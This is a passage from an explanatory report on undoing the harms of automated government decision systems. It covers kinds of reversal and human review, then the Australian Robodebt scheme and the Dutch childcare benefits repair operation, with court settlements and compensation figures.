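# Reversing the harms of automated decision systems, and the limits of human review case by case

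## What it means to reverse a decision, and what human review is

Governments and companies use software to decide who receives a benefit, which insurance claims to pay, which job applicants to interview and which posts to take down. A decision system is software that makes decisions about people or makes recommendations that staff usually follow. Some decision systems use machine learning, but many do not. A system that only compares two databases and does some simple arithmetic can stop somebody's income.

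Official definitions are mostly as broad. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets rules for Canada's federal departments, applies to any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, and it lists both rules-based systems and neural nets. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, also covers systems with and without AI. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, is narrower. It excludes software that merely applies a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's list of the payment cards it accepts. It is unclear how far this exclusion reaches, because a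 rule that stops a benefit above an income limit is also set in advance by a human, yet it uses personal information and can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

### Fixed rules and trained models

A rule-based system follows instructions that somebody wrote, such as "if the tax record shows more income than the claimant declared, stop the payment." A programmer can read the rule, and the same input always gives the same output.

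To build a trained model, developers instead collect past cases with known outcomes, such as ten thousand old benefit files that investigators marked as honest or fraudulent. A program then adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's output comes close to the recorded outcomes. The model returns a score for each new file, but nobody wrote down why one file scores 0.8 and another 0.3. If the investigators looked harder at one neighbourhood than at the rest, the model will probably reproduce that pattern. Trained models and fixed rules are often used together. The model produces the score, and a rule turns it into a decision, for example by stopping payment whenever the score is above 0.7.

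If a written rule is unlawful or mistaken, it is wrong for everyone it applied to, and an agency with decent records can list those people with a database query. A trained model's output is typically right for some people and wrong for others with the same score, so the agency still has to work out which of the people it flagged were flagged wrongly. But a sound rule applied to bad data also produces scattered mistakes, and an agency can always cancel everything a bad model produced without checking which outputs were right.

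### When a recommendation is a decision

*Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's findings on recruitment tools, reports evidence that software makes some of the decisions employers attribute to managers. Most of the British employers it covers described their software as advisory, as organisations often do, saying that the tool scores the candidates and a manager chooses. In one case study, a manager sees each candidate's answers with a red, amber or green rating. The manager was trained to review all of the scores, but in practice reads the green candidates first, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, although a human clicked the button, so only some applicants in the same recruitment round got a human decision.

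The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements. It recommends that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. It also cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 percent of cases. This may suggest that officers rely too heavily on the system, but it is weak evidence, because careful officers would also agree with a good system most of the time. A better test would be what officers did in the cases where the system was wrong.

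Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. The EDPS describes several routes to it, and to the silence that resembles it. Staff may assume that the software has expertise they lack, or they may fear the consequences if they override it and it later turns out to have been right. (To override is to replace the system's output with a different decision.)

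Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used a profiling algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had the formal power to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Warning advisers about automation bias does not help those who spot an error but are not allowed to correct it.

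### Four things that reversal can mean

Ruth, an invented claimant, receives £640 a month towards her rent. In March an agency's system finds wages on the tax record that she never declared. They belong to another woman with the same surname and date of birth. The system stops Ruth's payment. She falls behind with the rent, borrows £1,000 at a high rate of interest, and loses the flat in August. Her landlord lets it to someone else.

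In September, after a newspaper finds a few dozen similar cases, the agency announces that the system will not stop any more payments for now. Stopping further decisions is the weakest sense of reversal. It protects future claimants, but Ruth's payment stays stopped because the decision about her stands until somebody changes it.

Correction means changing a wrong individual decision, for example by cancelling a debt or restoring a payment. In October the agency accepts that the wages were not Ruth's. It restarts her monthly payment of £640 and pays her the £4,480 it had withheld over seven months. This corrects the error in the agency's records, but Ruth still has no flat.

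An agency can reverse its decisions in two ways. Individual assessment means examining one person's file to decide what the agency owes that person. Bulk correction means correcting a whole class of decisions without examining each file. For example, the agency could restore every payment that it stopped because of a match on surname and birth date. Bulk correction is much faster, but it will return money to some people who really had undeclared wages, and it can deliver only what the agency can work out from its own records. It works best where a replacement decision already exists for everybody. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and according to the EDPS about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. When the authorities gave in, they could use the teachers' grades instead.

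Repair means remedying the harm that followed from a wrong decision, such as lost housing, illness or further debt. For Ruth this might include the interest on the loan, her lost deposit, help with finding another home, and compensation for the months she spent on her sister's sofa. None of this is in the agency's database, so somebody has to ask Ruth, look at her papers, and judge whether she lost the flat because of the missing benefit. That is hard to judge if she was already a month behind in February. Repair therefore tends to require individual assessment even where correction does not. Some repairs are also impossible, such as returning Ruth to her flat, because another tenant now lives there.

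Withdrawal means taking the decision system out of use, so the agency has to do the work some other way or give it up. This differs from a pause, after which the agency can switch the system back on, perhaps with a better matching rule. Withdrawal protects Ruth from the same mistake next year but doesn't correct the last one. Some of what the system produced may also remain. If the agency passed a fraud marker about her to the local council, the marker stays in the council's files until someone deletes it.

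An agency can withdraw an automated system but leave its past decisions in force, or correct every known error and keep the system running.

### What makes a harm hard to reverse

Time is the most obvious factor. A payment in April would have saved Ruth's tenancy, but by September it was too late. Errors go undetected partly because, as the EDPS points out, people don't always know that an automated system has made a decision about them. The stopped payment looks to Ruth like a clerical mix-up in her case alone. Only someone who can see many files at once has much chance of noticing that the same thing happened to hundreds of people with common surnames.

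Missing records make decisions harder to reverse. Suppose the agency logged that it stopped the payment but not which wage record it relied on, and has since overwritten the tax data. It then can't list the people with false matches, and Ruth can't prove that she was one of them. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, asks organisations to keep an audit trail of the key points behind each decision. The guidance presents this mainly as a help to people who want to challenge a decision, but the trail also makes it possible to correct decisions in bulk years later.

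The knock-on losses involve other people. The landlord and the lender each acted on the fact that Ruth had not paid, and the agency's admission of error doesn't oblige either of them to undo anything. With each step away from the original decision, the agency has less power to put things right, and it becomes harder to show that the decision caused the loss.

Some losses, most plainly a death, have no remedy. If Ruth's health breaks down, or a child spends two years in another household because her own fell apart, paying compensation can acknowledge the loss but can't undo it.

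The Canadian directive sorts systems into four impact levels before they go live. The effects of decisions at Level I are often "reversible and brief", at Level II likely reversible and short-term, at Level III difficult to reverse and ongoing, and at Level IV "irreversible and perpetual". In the text as it stood in April 2024, software could decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Reversibility thus helps to determine how much human review a system gets. But reversibility depends on the person as well as on the type of decision. A stopped payment is brief and reversible for a claimant with savings, but it was neither for Ruth. The ICO similarly notes that decisions made at scale may have a significant effect on some people and not on others. It advises organisations that can't reliably tell the two groups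 apart to apply the safeguards to every decision.

### Who looks at a decision, and when

Human review takes three forms. In prior review, a human examines a decision before it takes effect. In review on request, a human examines a decision only after the affected person objects or appeals. In a sample audit, a human examines a random sample of decisions to find faults in the system.

Only prior review could have kept Ruth in her flat without any effort on her part. A reviewer with both records open would see two different addresses and leave the payment alone, but would miss the mismatch if the screen showed only "undeclared wages: yes". In practice, prior review leaves out people whose files get only a glance, like the red candidates in the ICO's case study, even though on paper it covers everyone. It is also a poor way to find patterns, because ten reviewers might each fix a handful of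 false surname matches without anyone realising that they are all the same fault. A review can also come before the formal decision and still be too late. The EDPS gives the example of suspects whom a system picks out for arrest and search, and whom officers release after a human assessment.

Unlike the other two kinds of review, review on request includes the affected person's own evidence. Ruth can say that she has never worked for the company. But she has to know that she can object, understand the letter, and be well enough to act on it. If a person doesn't object, the wrong decision stands. Review on request can also be too slow. Under the British rules, an organisation has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex, while rent is usually due every month.

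The ICO suggests that if reviewers regularly change decisions when people challenge them, the system itself may be at fault. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes how a European data protection authority investigated an online platform after 171 people complained. The authority fined the company because its software had deactivated accounts, and with them people's chance to earn, without any human assessment. The fine can still be appealed. Complaints don't show how often a system makes mistakes, however, because the people who complain are not a random sample of those affected.

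An agency needs to audit a sample of its decisions to estimate its error rate. Say it has stopped 100,000 payments and auditors open 1,000 of the files at random. If 2 percent of the stops were wrong, they should find about 20, enough to establish that there is a problem and roughly how big it is. About 1,980 other people with wrong decisions are outside the sample. The sample can also miss small groups entirely. If a fault affects only 200 people, a 1 percent sample will contain two of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.99^200, or 13 percent. The EDPS raises both concerns and adds that such an audit looks at decisions that have already taken effect. The audit helps people outside the sample only if the agency acts on it, for instance with a bulk correction.

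British guidance distinguishes between prior review, review on request and spot checks, though its terms are slightly confusing. The ICO calls prior review "human involvement" and review on request "human intervention", and holds that spot checks can replace neither. The distinction has become more important since Parliament changed the law in 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* (2026), the ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The law now relies more on review on request, and so on people's readiness to object.

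Any form of review can be a mere formality. Meaningful human review is done by someone with the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome. The ICO's criteria for human involvement are similar: in every case, the reviewer should be able to influence the result, have discretion to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. The ICO doesn't list time, but the EDPS does. The EDPS also adopts a condition from work by Sterz and colleagues, that reviewers should have "fitting intentions". An official with a monthly target for stopped payments may have the time, information, competence and authority to override a decision, but still not look hard for reasons to do so.

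### Two disputes

People who study, run or suffer from automated decision systems disagree about whether it is too late to remove the systems or undo what they did. Some hold that organisations adopted them faster than anyone could write rules for them, and that too much now depends on them to do either. Others reply that software can be switched off, and that authorities can correct past decisions when a court or parliament requires it.

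They also disagree about whether automation can keep growing while a person still examines each case. The ICO observes that employers buy recruitment tools to reduce human labour, yet it wants meaningful human involvement for every candidate wherever an employer claims that humans decide. Some think software can do the routine work and leave staff enough time to examine each decision properly. Others expect the number of decisions to grow faster than the number of reviewers, until review becomes a formality.

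## Robodebt in Australia: debts cancelled in bulk, other losses still being compensated

Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used software to claim back welfare payments, in many cases from people who owed nothing. The software applied a fixed rule and some division, with no machine learning. The government later cancelled the debts in bulk and refunded what it had collected, but compensation for other losses is taking much longer.

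### How averaging produced a debt

People who claim benefits in Australia report their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, which sets their payments accordingly. The tax office also records their pay, but as a total for a longer period. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judgment approving a first settlement with the people affected, Justice Murphy explains how the Robodebt system combined the two records. It divided the tax office's total evenly among the fortnights it covered, treated the result as the person's income in each one, and compared it with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the system could record an overpayment.

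Daniel, an invented claimant, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December, or A$26,000 in total, and then his job ends. From January to June he claims benefit and truthfully reports no income. Under a simplified rule, with figures that are not the real Australian rates, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a claimant earns above A$200 a fortnight. Daniel is entitled to the full A$600 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$7,800, and Centrelink pays him that amount.

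Daniel's tax record shows income of A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, or A$800 above the allowance. On these figures, his benefit should have been A$400 lower in each of the 13 fortnights he claimed. He therefore gets a demand for A$5,200, although he owes nothing.

Daniel's tax record is correct, whereas Ruth's benefit stopped because of another woman's wages. The mistake in his case is to infer his earnings in a particular fortnight from a yearly total. Suppose his neighbour earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit from January to June and declared none of her earnings. Her tax record would also show A$26,000, so the yearly total could not distinguish her from Daniel, but Centrelink really would have overpaid her by A$5,200.

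Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Terry Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, reports that fewer than one in ten of the department's clients had steady incomes, according to its own data. Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. Someone who claims all year, and earns A$400 a fortnight for half of it and nothing for the rest, averages A$200. She seems never to have exceeded the allowance, as if Centrelink had paid her too little. But the system looked for overpayments, so only the errors against claimants became debts.

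### Who had to prove what

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved a second settlement, describes how a mismatch could become a debt. The person had to supply enough information to explain the difference, and if they didn't, the department determined that they owed the money.

An official could have settled Daniel's case by asking his employer when he worked there, the kind of check that staff made before Robodebt. Under the automated process, Daniel had to find payslips or bank statements himself. If he was ill, or had moved and never saw the letter, he owed A$5,200 by default. The government could then take the money from his later benefits, tax refund or bank account, and it also used private debt collectors.

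Whoever claims a debt normally has to prove it. Carney lists the reversal of that burden among the scheme's legal faults, along with using average income in place of actual income and failing to apply the correct standard of proof. He also points to one of the scheme's official names, the Online Compliance Initiative. Its designers meant to make people use a website instead of Centrelink's offices and phone lines. At one stage, phone numbers and email addresses were deliberately left off the notices.

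### Why it lasted four years

The fault was easy to understand, and government lawyers had noticed it before the scheme began. Beach quotes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that the government set up in August 2022 and which reported in July 2023. According to the commission, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March a draft Cabinet proposal said no new legislation was needed. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The budget measure that included Robodebt was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

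The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017 and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

During that time, some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace an agency's decision with its own. The tribunal rightly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in many cases. These rulings helped the people who had appealed but hardly affected the system, because the department continued to average everyone else's income.

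Carney, an emeritus professor of law, sat part-time on the tribunal for nearly forty years and helped to rule Robodebt unlawful. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), he finds that the reforms made since Robodebt have restored adequate ways to put right an individual grievance but have neglected harm that a system does to many people at once. He proposes new regulatory bodies and oversight that doesn't wait for a complaint, and he cites a later system of penalties for jobseekers as a sign that the problem remains. The tribunal's record strongly supports him on the limits of individual appeals. It is weaker evidence for a new regulator, because the department had already gone ahead despite legal warnings and might have treated a regulator's warnings the same way.

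### How the government undid the debts

The scheme ended in November 2019, under pressure from two court cases. On 19 November, clients of the law firm Gordon Legal began a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone in a similar position. On 27 November, Justice Davies of the Federal Court made an order in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a separate case about one woman's debt. Carney cites the order to support the conclusion that Robodebt decisions were legally "irrational", because no real evidence supported them. The same objection applied to every debt based on averaging alone.

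The government then promised to withdraw the debts and refund the money. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, paid most of the refunds in late 2020, according to its *Robodebt class action settlement*. By the first settlement, it had returned A$707.9 million of the roughly A$751 million it had collected. On 11 June 2021, the court declared that a debt decision was invalid if it relied solely on averaged tax data and the government had no other evidence that the person probably earned a constant amount. The declarations gave legal effect to the cancellations and refunds.

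Two of the sums involved are easy to confuse: what the government demanded and what it collected.

| Sum | Amount | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Debts raised | At least A$1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people | The government cancelled them |
| Money collected on those debts | About A$751 million, from about 381,000 people | The government promised to refund all of it and paid most refunds in late 2020 |
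| First settlement | About A$112 million, including legal costs | Eligible people received payments in September 2022 |
| Second settlement | Up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation | The court approved it on 23 June 2026 |

The government collected only A$751 million of the A$1.763 billion it demanded, so it had nothing to refund on the other A$1 billion or so. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* treats the full amount as collected when it reports that the scheme "recovered A$1.76 billion". It also gives a total of A$2.4 billion for repayments and compensation, a figure that appears in many accounts. That total is correct only if it includes the cancelled demands. The refunds and both settlements together come to about A$1.41 billion.

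The number of people is less certain than the amount of money. The Royal Commission, as Carney cites it, counted 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. That is many more people than the court counted, but the commission's total of A$1.751 billion is nearly the same as the court's.

### Why nobody had to open each file

The government could cancel Daniel's debt without finding out when he had worked, because the debt was calculated using an unlawful method. It also had records of whom it had charged and how much each person had paid, so it could work out the refunds.

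Bulk correction probably helped some people who had been overpaid, like Daniel's neighbour. Unless the government had other evidence of her steady earnings, her debt was as invalid as his.

The government still had to sort people into groups. Services Australia's *Implementation Plan for Settlement Distribution Scheme* (2021) starts with categorising the debts, then finding and notifying those affected. Some claimants had answered the letters with payslips or bank statements, and the department had calculated their debts from actual income. Those debts stood. Others had received an averaged debt that the department later recalculated with better information, which showed that they owed at least as much as they had paid. Murphy put the combined size of these two groups at about 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action, and they received nothing from the first settlement. Their lawyers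 argued that an unlawful letter had tainted even an accurate debt, but Murphy thought the argument would probably fail at trial.

### What the refunds left out

The first settlement mainly compensated people for the several years they had spent without their money, a loss that the 2020 refunds had not covered. Services Australia calculated simple interest for each day a person had been without the money, then divided what remained of the fund in proportion to that interest. Services Australia (2022) told recipients that those who had repaid more and waited longer would get more. Murphy accepted legal costs of A$8.4 million, which left about A$103.6 million for about 394,000 eligible people, or roughly A$260 each if everyone took part.

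The formula used only dates and amounts, so the settlement was also handled in bulk, and it could not account for distress. About 52,000 people who had received an unlawful demand but never paid anything got nothing, however long it had frightened them, because they had made no repayments on which to calculate interest. Murphy considered the negligence claims, which included distress, weak. He also read objections from people who described hardship, shame and thoughts of suicide, and heard from a mother whose son had died by suicide after receiving a demand.

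The settlement might have been final if the Royal Commission had not followed. Murphy had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to call it a "stuff-up". The commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both.

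The two sides reached an agreement after mediation in July 2025, and the government announced it that September. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland quoted the commission's description of Robodebt as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", but the government settled without admitting liability. Justice Beach set aside the 2021 settlement orders with both sides' consent and approved the new terms on 23 June 2026. No court has tried the misfeasance claim, though Beach thought it was stronger for the years from 2017.

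### How the new scheme sets each payment

Gordon Legal administers the new scheme and offers most eligible people a choice between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for people who paid money towards a debt based wholly on averaging, or who paid more than a later recalculation showed they owed. They don't have to prove any further loss. People who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some other loss. Like the Dutch lump sums for parents in the childcare benefits scandal, the fixed payments spare many people a detailed inquiry.

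An individual assessment can bring much more. It covers financial losses beyond the debt, up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience resulting from a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. Aggravated damages are uncapped and apply where the way the government asserted the debt made the harm worse. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, claimants must show on the balance of probabilities that the debt "materially contributed" to a financial loss or injury. They can ask for a reassessment if they disagree with the result. If claims exceed the money available, Gordon Legal will reduce individual awards proportionately, but the evidence before Beach suggested that claimants would get close to the full assessed amounts.

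For the first time, bereaved people can also claim if the debt materially contributed to the death of someone close to them and that death caused them a recognised psychiatric illness. The estate of the person who died can claim funeral costs. TRT World reports that the Royal Commission found at least three known suicides. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* reports that two of the mothers who addressed the court in June were Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. Beach wrote that no amount of money could be adequate.

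Proof is a problem for people with serious claims. One objector told the court that many people caught up in Robodebt had been too poor to see a doctor at the time and unable to keep records. Beach replied that the administrator would no doubt be sensible about missing documents. But under the notice, anyone claiming for personal injury must provide supporting material from a medical practitioner, so it is unclear how lenient the administrator can be. The assessments are also expensive. Gordon Legal estimated that running the whole scheme would cost A$56.9 million, or about A$455 for each person who registered, which the government pays separately from the compensation.

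### The people who did not register

About 116,000 people registered by the 6 March 2026 deadline. The court also accepted late registrations up to 15 May, and The New Daily put the total at about 125,000.

The number of people who could have registered is less clear, because Beach gives a registration rate of about 34.4 percent but not the number eligible. If the rate refers to the 116,000, it implies a pool of about 337,000. Murphy's figures from 2021 suggest a larger pool of 446,000, made up of 433,000 people with unlawful debts and 13,000 who had paid more than their recalculated debts. The new scheme also admits some people whom the first one excluded. The New Daily estimates that Robodebt affected about 450,000 people, and 125,000 registrations would be 28 percent of that number. On any of these figures, around two-thirds or more of the people who could have claimed did not register,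 and some of those who did may be ineligible.

People who didn't answer the letter about the new fund get nothing from it, though they keep their refunds and any payment from the first settlement. Unless they opted out, the new settlement still binds them, and they can't bring the same claims in another case. Robodebt had also charged people who failed to answer a letter. Beach declined to treat the rate as a sign of satisfaction or discontent. He said many of the people affected probably struggle with officialdom, and some may have stayed away for that reason.

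Low registration also helped make the fixed payments affordable. If all 394,000 people eligible for money in 2021 had claimed A$1,750, the total would have been about A$690 million, well above the A$475 million in the fund. The November 2025 notice gave a range of A$750 to A$1,750 for this payment, and the approved scheme uses the top of that range. Any money left over in the fund goes back to the government.

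In the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the government promises not to tax the compensation, count it as income or recover benefits from it. When Beach approved the settlement, all fixed payments were projected to go out by February 2027 and all individual awards by the end of July 2028. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated on 21 October 2026, reported that Gordon Legal expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual awards in mid-2028. It did not report that any payment had been made. Somebody who fell ill after a demand in 2015 may therefore wait about thirteen years for compensation.

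## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: repair by individual assessment

Australia could use its own records to refund Robodebt money, but the Netherlands decided to examine nearly 70,000 families' files one by one. For years, its tax administration had ordered parents to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros and often without good reason. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The repair operation, which began in 2020, had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and thousands of parents were still waiting for a decision on their losses.

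### How parents came under suspicion

Childcare benefit covers part of what a parent pays for a nursery or childminder. The tax administration pays it in advance and settles the exact amount later, so it often has to ask parents to repay some of the money.

From 2013 the tax administration used a model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. The model was trained on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and officials opened the files with the highest scores. For part of this time its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials were not told why a file had scored highly. They knew only that something might be wrong with it, and could ask the parent for contracts, invoices and bank statements until they found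 a gap.

The model did not stop any payments. Officials did that, after looking at the file, so on paper a human reviewed every case.

Other parents came under suspicion without a score. A fraud team called CAF investigated childminding agencies it suspected of helping parents to cheat, and officials then stopped the benefits of an agency's customers as a group. Officials could also label a person as having acted with intent or gross negligence. People who wrongly received this label could not get a personal payment plan, according to *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), the state secretary's progress report on the repair operation.

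### A small shortfall and a large debt

Nadia, an invented parent, has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. Her benefit covers €10,000 and she has to pay the other €2,000, but she pays only €1,700. The nursery has therefore received €11,700, or 97.5 percent of its fees. If her benefit fell in proportion, she would be entitled to €9,750 and would have to repay €250. The tax administration would instead have demanded the whole €10,000 back.

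The courts allowed this for years. Jaeger (2023), a Dutch law firm, describes a ruling which found that the administrative courts did not consider the consequences of such decisions until 23 October 2019. If they had applied the principle of proportionality, they would have counted what the parent had paid, and the debt would have been smaller. According to the ruling, parents had not had adequate legal protection. An appeal before that date was of little use to Nadia because the judge applied the same rule as the official.

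### How much the model contributed

Amnesty treats the model as a central cause. It argues that using nationality amounted to racial profiling, and that the model directed officials towards people already more likely to face suspicion. Rulings by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights support the claim of discrimination. According to Palmen, by the end of 2025 the institute had ruled on 31 individual complaints and found indirect racial discrimination in 27, direct discrimination in one, and none in three. But these rulings cover only people who complained, and discrimination can come from an official's suspicions as well as from a model's scores.

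The main counterargument is about timing. The repair operation pays off private debts that families ran up from January 2006, seven years before the model came into use. The CAF investigations also started from suspicions about agencies rather than the model's scores. Once an official had found Nadia's missing €300, she owed €10,000, whether a model, a colleague or an anonymous tip had led the official to her file.

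The model probably had more influence on which parents came under scrutiny than on how much they had to repay. It is unclear how many people it affected, because the government's count of victims does not separate the parents the model selected from the others. The repair operation does not depend on that distinction. De Vries (2023), then the state secretary responsible, told parliament that it also covers parents whom the government may have treated lawfully but for whom the law was too harsh. Switching off the model in, say, 2015 would have left both the CAF team and the all-or-nothing rule in place.

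### The stages of repair

Parents had to apply by the end of 2023. An agency created for the purpose, known by its Dutch initials UHT, then took each parent through up to four stages.

The first test was a quick check for signs that the parent was a victim. Anyone who passed received €30,000. UHT finished these tests at the end of 2024.

In the full assessment that came next, a personal case handler went through the tax administration's systems year by year, listened to the parent's account and explained what had happened. If the parent was a victim, the case handler apologised on the government's behalf. An independent committee reviewed every planned rejection. In 2025 it disagreed with UHT in just over 3 percent of cases, and UHT always followed its advice.

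At this stage parents get back what the tax administration wrongly took, plus 25 percent of that amount for financial damage and €500 for each half-year that the trouble lasted. Suppose Nadia repaid her €10,000 and waited ten years for a decision. Leaving interest aside, the formula gives her €10,000 + €2,500 + €10,000 = €22,500, but she would receive the minimum of €30,000. So even in the full assessment, a formula sets the compensation for what followed from the debt. The individual part is finding out what happened and in which years.

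A parent who disagrees can object. UHT had received 19,903 objections under all its schemes by the end of 2025, of which 13,987 concerned the full assessment. Of the objections it decided, it upheld 21 percent fully and 16 percent partly. It closed nearly half of the objections without a decision, often because the two sides had settled.

Finally, parents can claim for additional damage if their losses exceed what the formula gives them, for example because they lost a house, a job or their health. They must go through the full assessment first. By the end of 2025, 3,337 parents had taken the €30,000 and declined a full assessment, so they could not make this claim.

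### What the first test missed

*Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the government's written answers to members of parliament, reports that by March 2026 around 69,000 people had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims. Of these, 14,805, or about a third, had failed the first test and were recognised only at the full assessment. Another 92 failed both and were recognised after an objection.

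Palmen attributes the difference to the time and information available at the full assessment, and to the greater opportunity it gives parents to tell their story. This is good evidence for individual assessment. If the government had relied on the quick check alone, a third of the people it now accepts as victims would have received nothing.

The first test did not recognise roughly 40,000 applicants as victims, and 5,286 of them dropped out before the full assessment. About four in ten of those who continued turned out to be victims. The rate is probably lower among the dropouts, since people with weak cases have more reason to give up, but even half that rate would mean about 1,100 victims among them.

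Some families may also have been compensated by mistake. Welingelichte Kringen's *Hoofdprijs*, which relays reporting by the newspaper NRC, describes a family that received about €690,000 because the government assumed it had stopped the mother's benefit without warning. A court later accepted a register of letters as evidence that the tax administration had repeatedly asked her for proof between 2007 and 2009, and found that the family had not been victims of bias. NRC reported that thousands of parents may have received compensation on the same assumption. The family's lawyer called the court's reasoning too simple and expected to appeal.

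The government's auditors examined the register only in 2025, after UHT had decided most of the cases. Palmen reports that they found it reliable, and that UHT's failure to use it may mean some payments were unlawful. But a parent who received a warning letter may still have lost a whole benefit over a small shortfall, so the register alone isn't enough to decide who deserved compensation.

### Staff, files and missed deadlines

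UHT grew from the equivalent of 420 full-time posts in January 2021 to 2,320 in January 2025, then shrank to 1,562 by January 2026 as the full assessments came to an end.

In 2024 UHT closed about 22,600 full assessments, its highest annual total, with an average of about 2,200 full-time posts, or about ten assessments per post. This ratio understates how many assessments a case handler could complete, because UHT's staff also dealt with objections, children's payments and requests for documents. The government told parliament that it couldn't work out how many files one employee completes in a year, since several kinds of staff contribute to each file.

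Some of the work was slow no matter who did it. A parent's file could run from a few dozen pages to more than a thousand, and staff had to black out other people's details before releasing it. This took an average of 91 days in 2025, mostly because of backlogs, and 45 days in 2026. UHT piloted sending some objections to an outside company, but this was no faster because of IT problems and the handover of cases. Lawyers were also scarce. By January 2026 the subsidised legal aid scheme had matched 19,446 parents with 254 lawyers, or about 77 parents per lawyer.

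Objections took longest. The law allows 12 weeks when an advisory committee is involved, with one possible extension of six weeks. In the last four months of 2025, the committee's part alone took an average of 21 weeks from the day it had a complete file.

A parent whose decision was late could ask a court to set a deadline, with a daily penalty if UHT missed it. By the end of 2025 the courts had set 17,937 deadlines, and UHT had missed 14,083 of them, or 79 percent. It had paid more than €59 million in penalties for late decisions. Palmen reports that UHT now meets most court deadlines for full assessments, but not those for objections or additional damage.

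In a survey in the third quarter of 2025, parents who had completed the process gave the full assessment 7.1 out of 10 and their personal case handlers 8.2. The objection procedure did worse. In the last quarter of the year, 41 percent gave it a failing grade, and 47 percent thought the outcome did justice to their situation. Individual assessment includes a conversation in which an official explains what went wrong and apologises, which bulk correction does not offer.

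### Where the money went

About €1.7 billion of the €6.9 billion spent by the end of 2025, or a quarter, was compensation from the €30,000 scheme and the full assessments. Some of the rest reached families in other forms. The amounts marked "estimate" in the table are the number of recipients multiplied by the average or fixed payment.

| Purpose | Amount to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| €30,000 scheme and full assessments | About €1.7 billion |
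| Debts to public bodies that the government wrote off | About €1.06 billion |
| Payments to 115,368 children, at about €7,000 each | About €0.8 billion (estimate) |
| Private debts that the government paid off or refunded | About €0.22 billion |
| About 1,700 settlements for additional damage, at €76,000 each | About €0.13 billion (estimate) |
| Penalties for late decisions | About €0.06 billion |
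| Payments to 5,261 former partners, at €10,000 each | About €0.05 billion (estimate) |
| Everything else | About €2.9 billion |

The last row includes the agency itself, the support that municipalities give families, and other awards for additional damage. The actual total may be larger than shown, because the government may not have charged every written-off debt to the operation's budget.

The government has budgeted about €4.3 billion from 2026 onwards, with roughly a quarter of it, nearly €1.1 billion, reserved for running the schemes. The committee that advises on objections will cost almost €30 million in 2026. It closed 2,098 objections in 2025, including those that parents withdrew, and at that pace each would cost about €14,000.

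### A queue of fifteen years

Claims for additional damage originally went to the Committee for Actual Damage, which made the fullest kind of individual assessment by working out what each parent had actually lost. For Nadia, the committee would ask whether she lost her job because of the debt, what she would otherwise have earned, and for how long.

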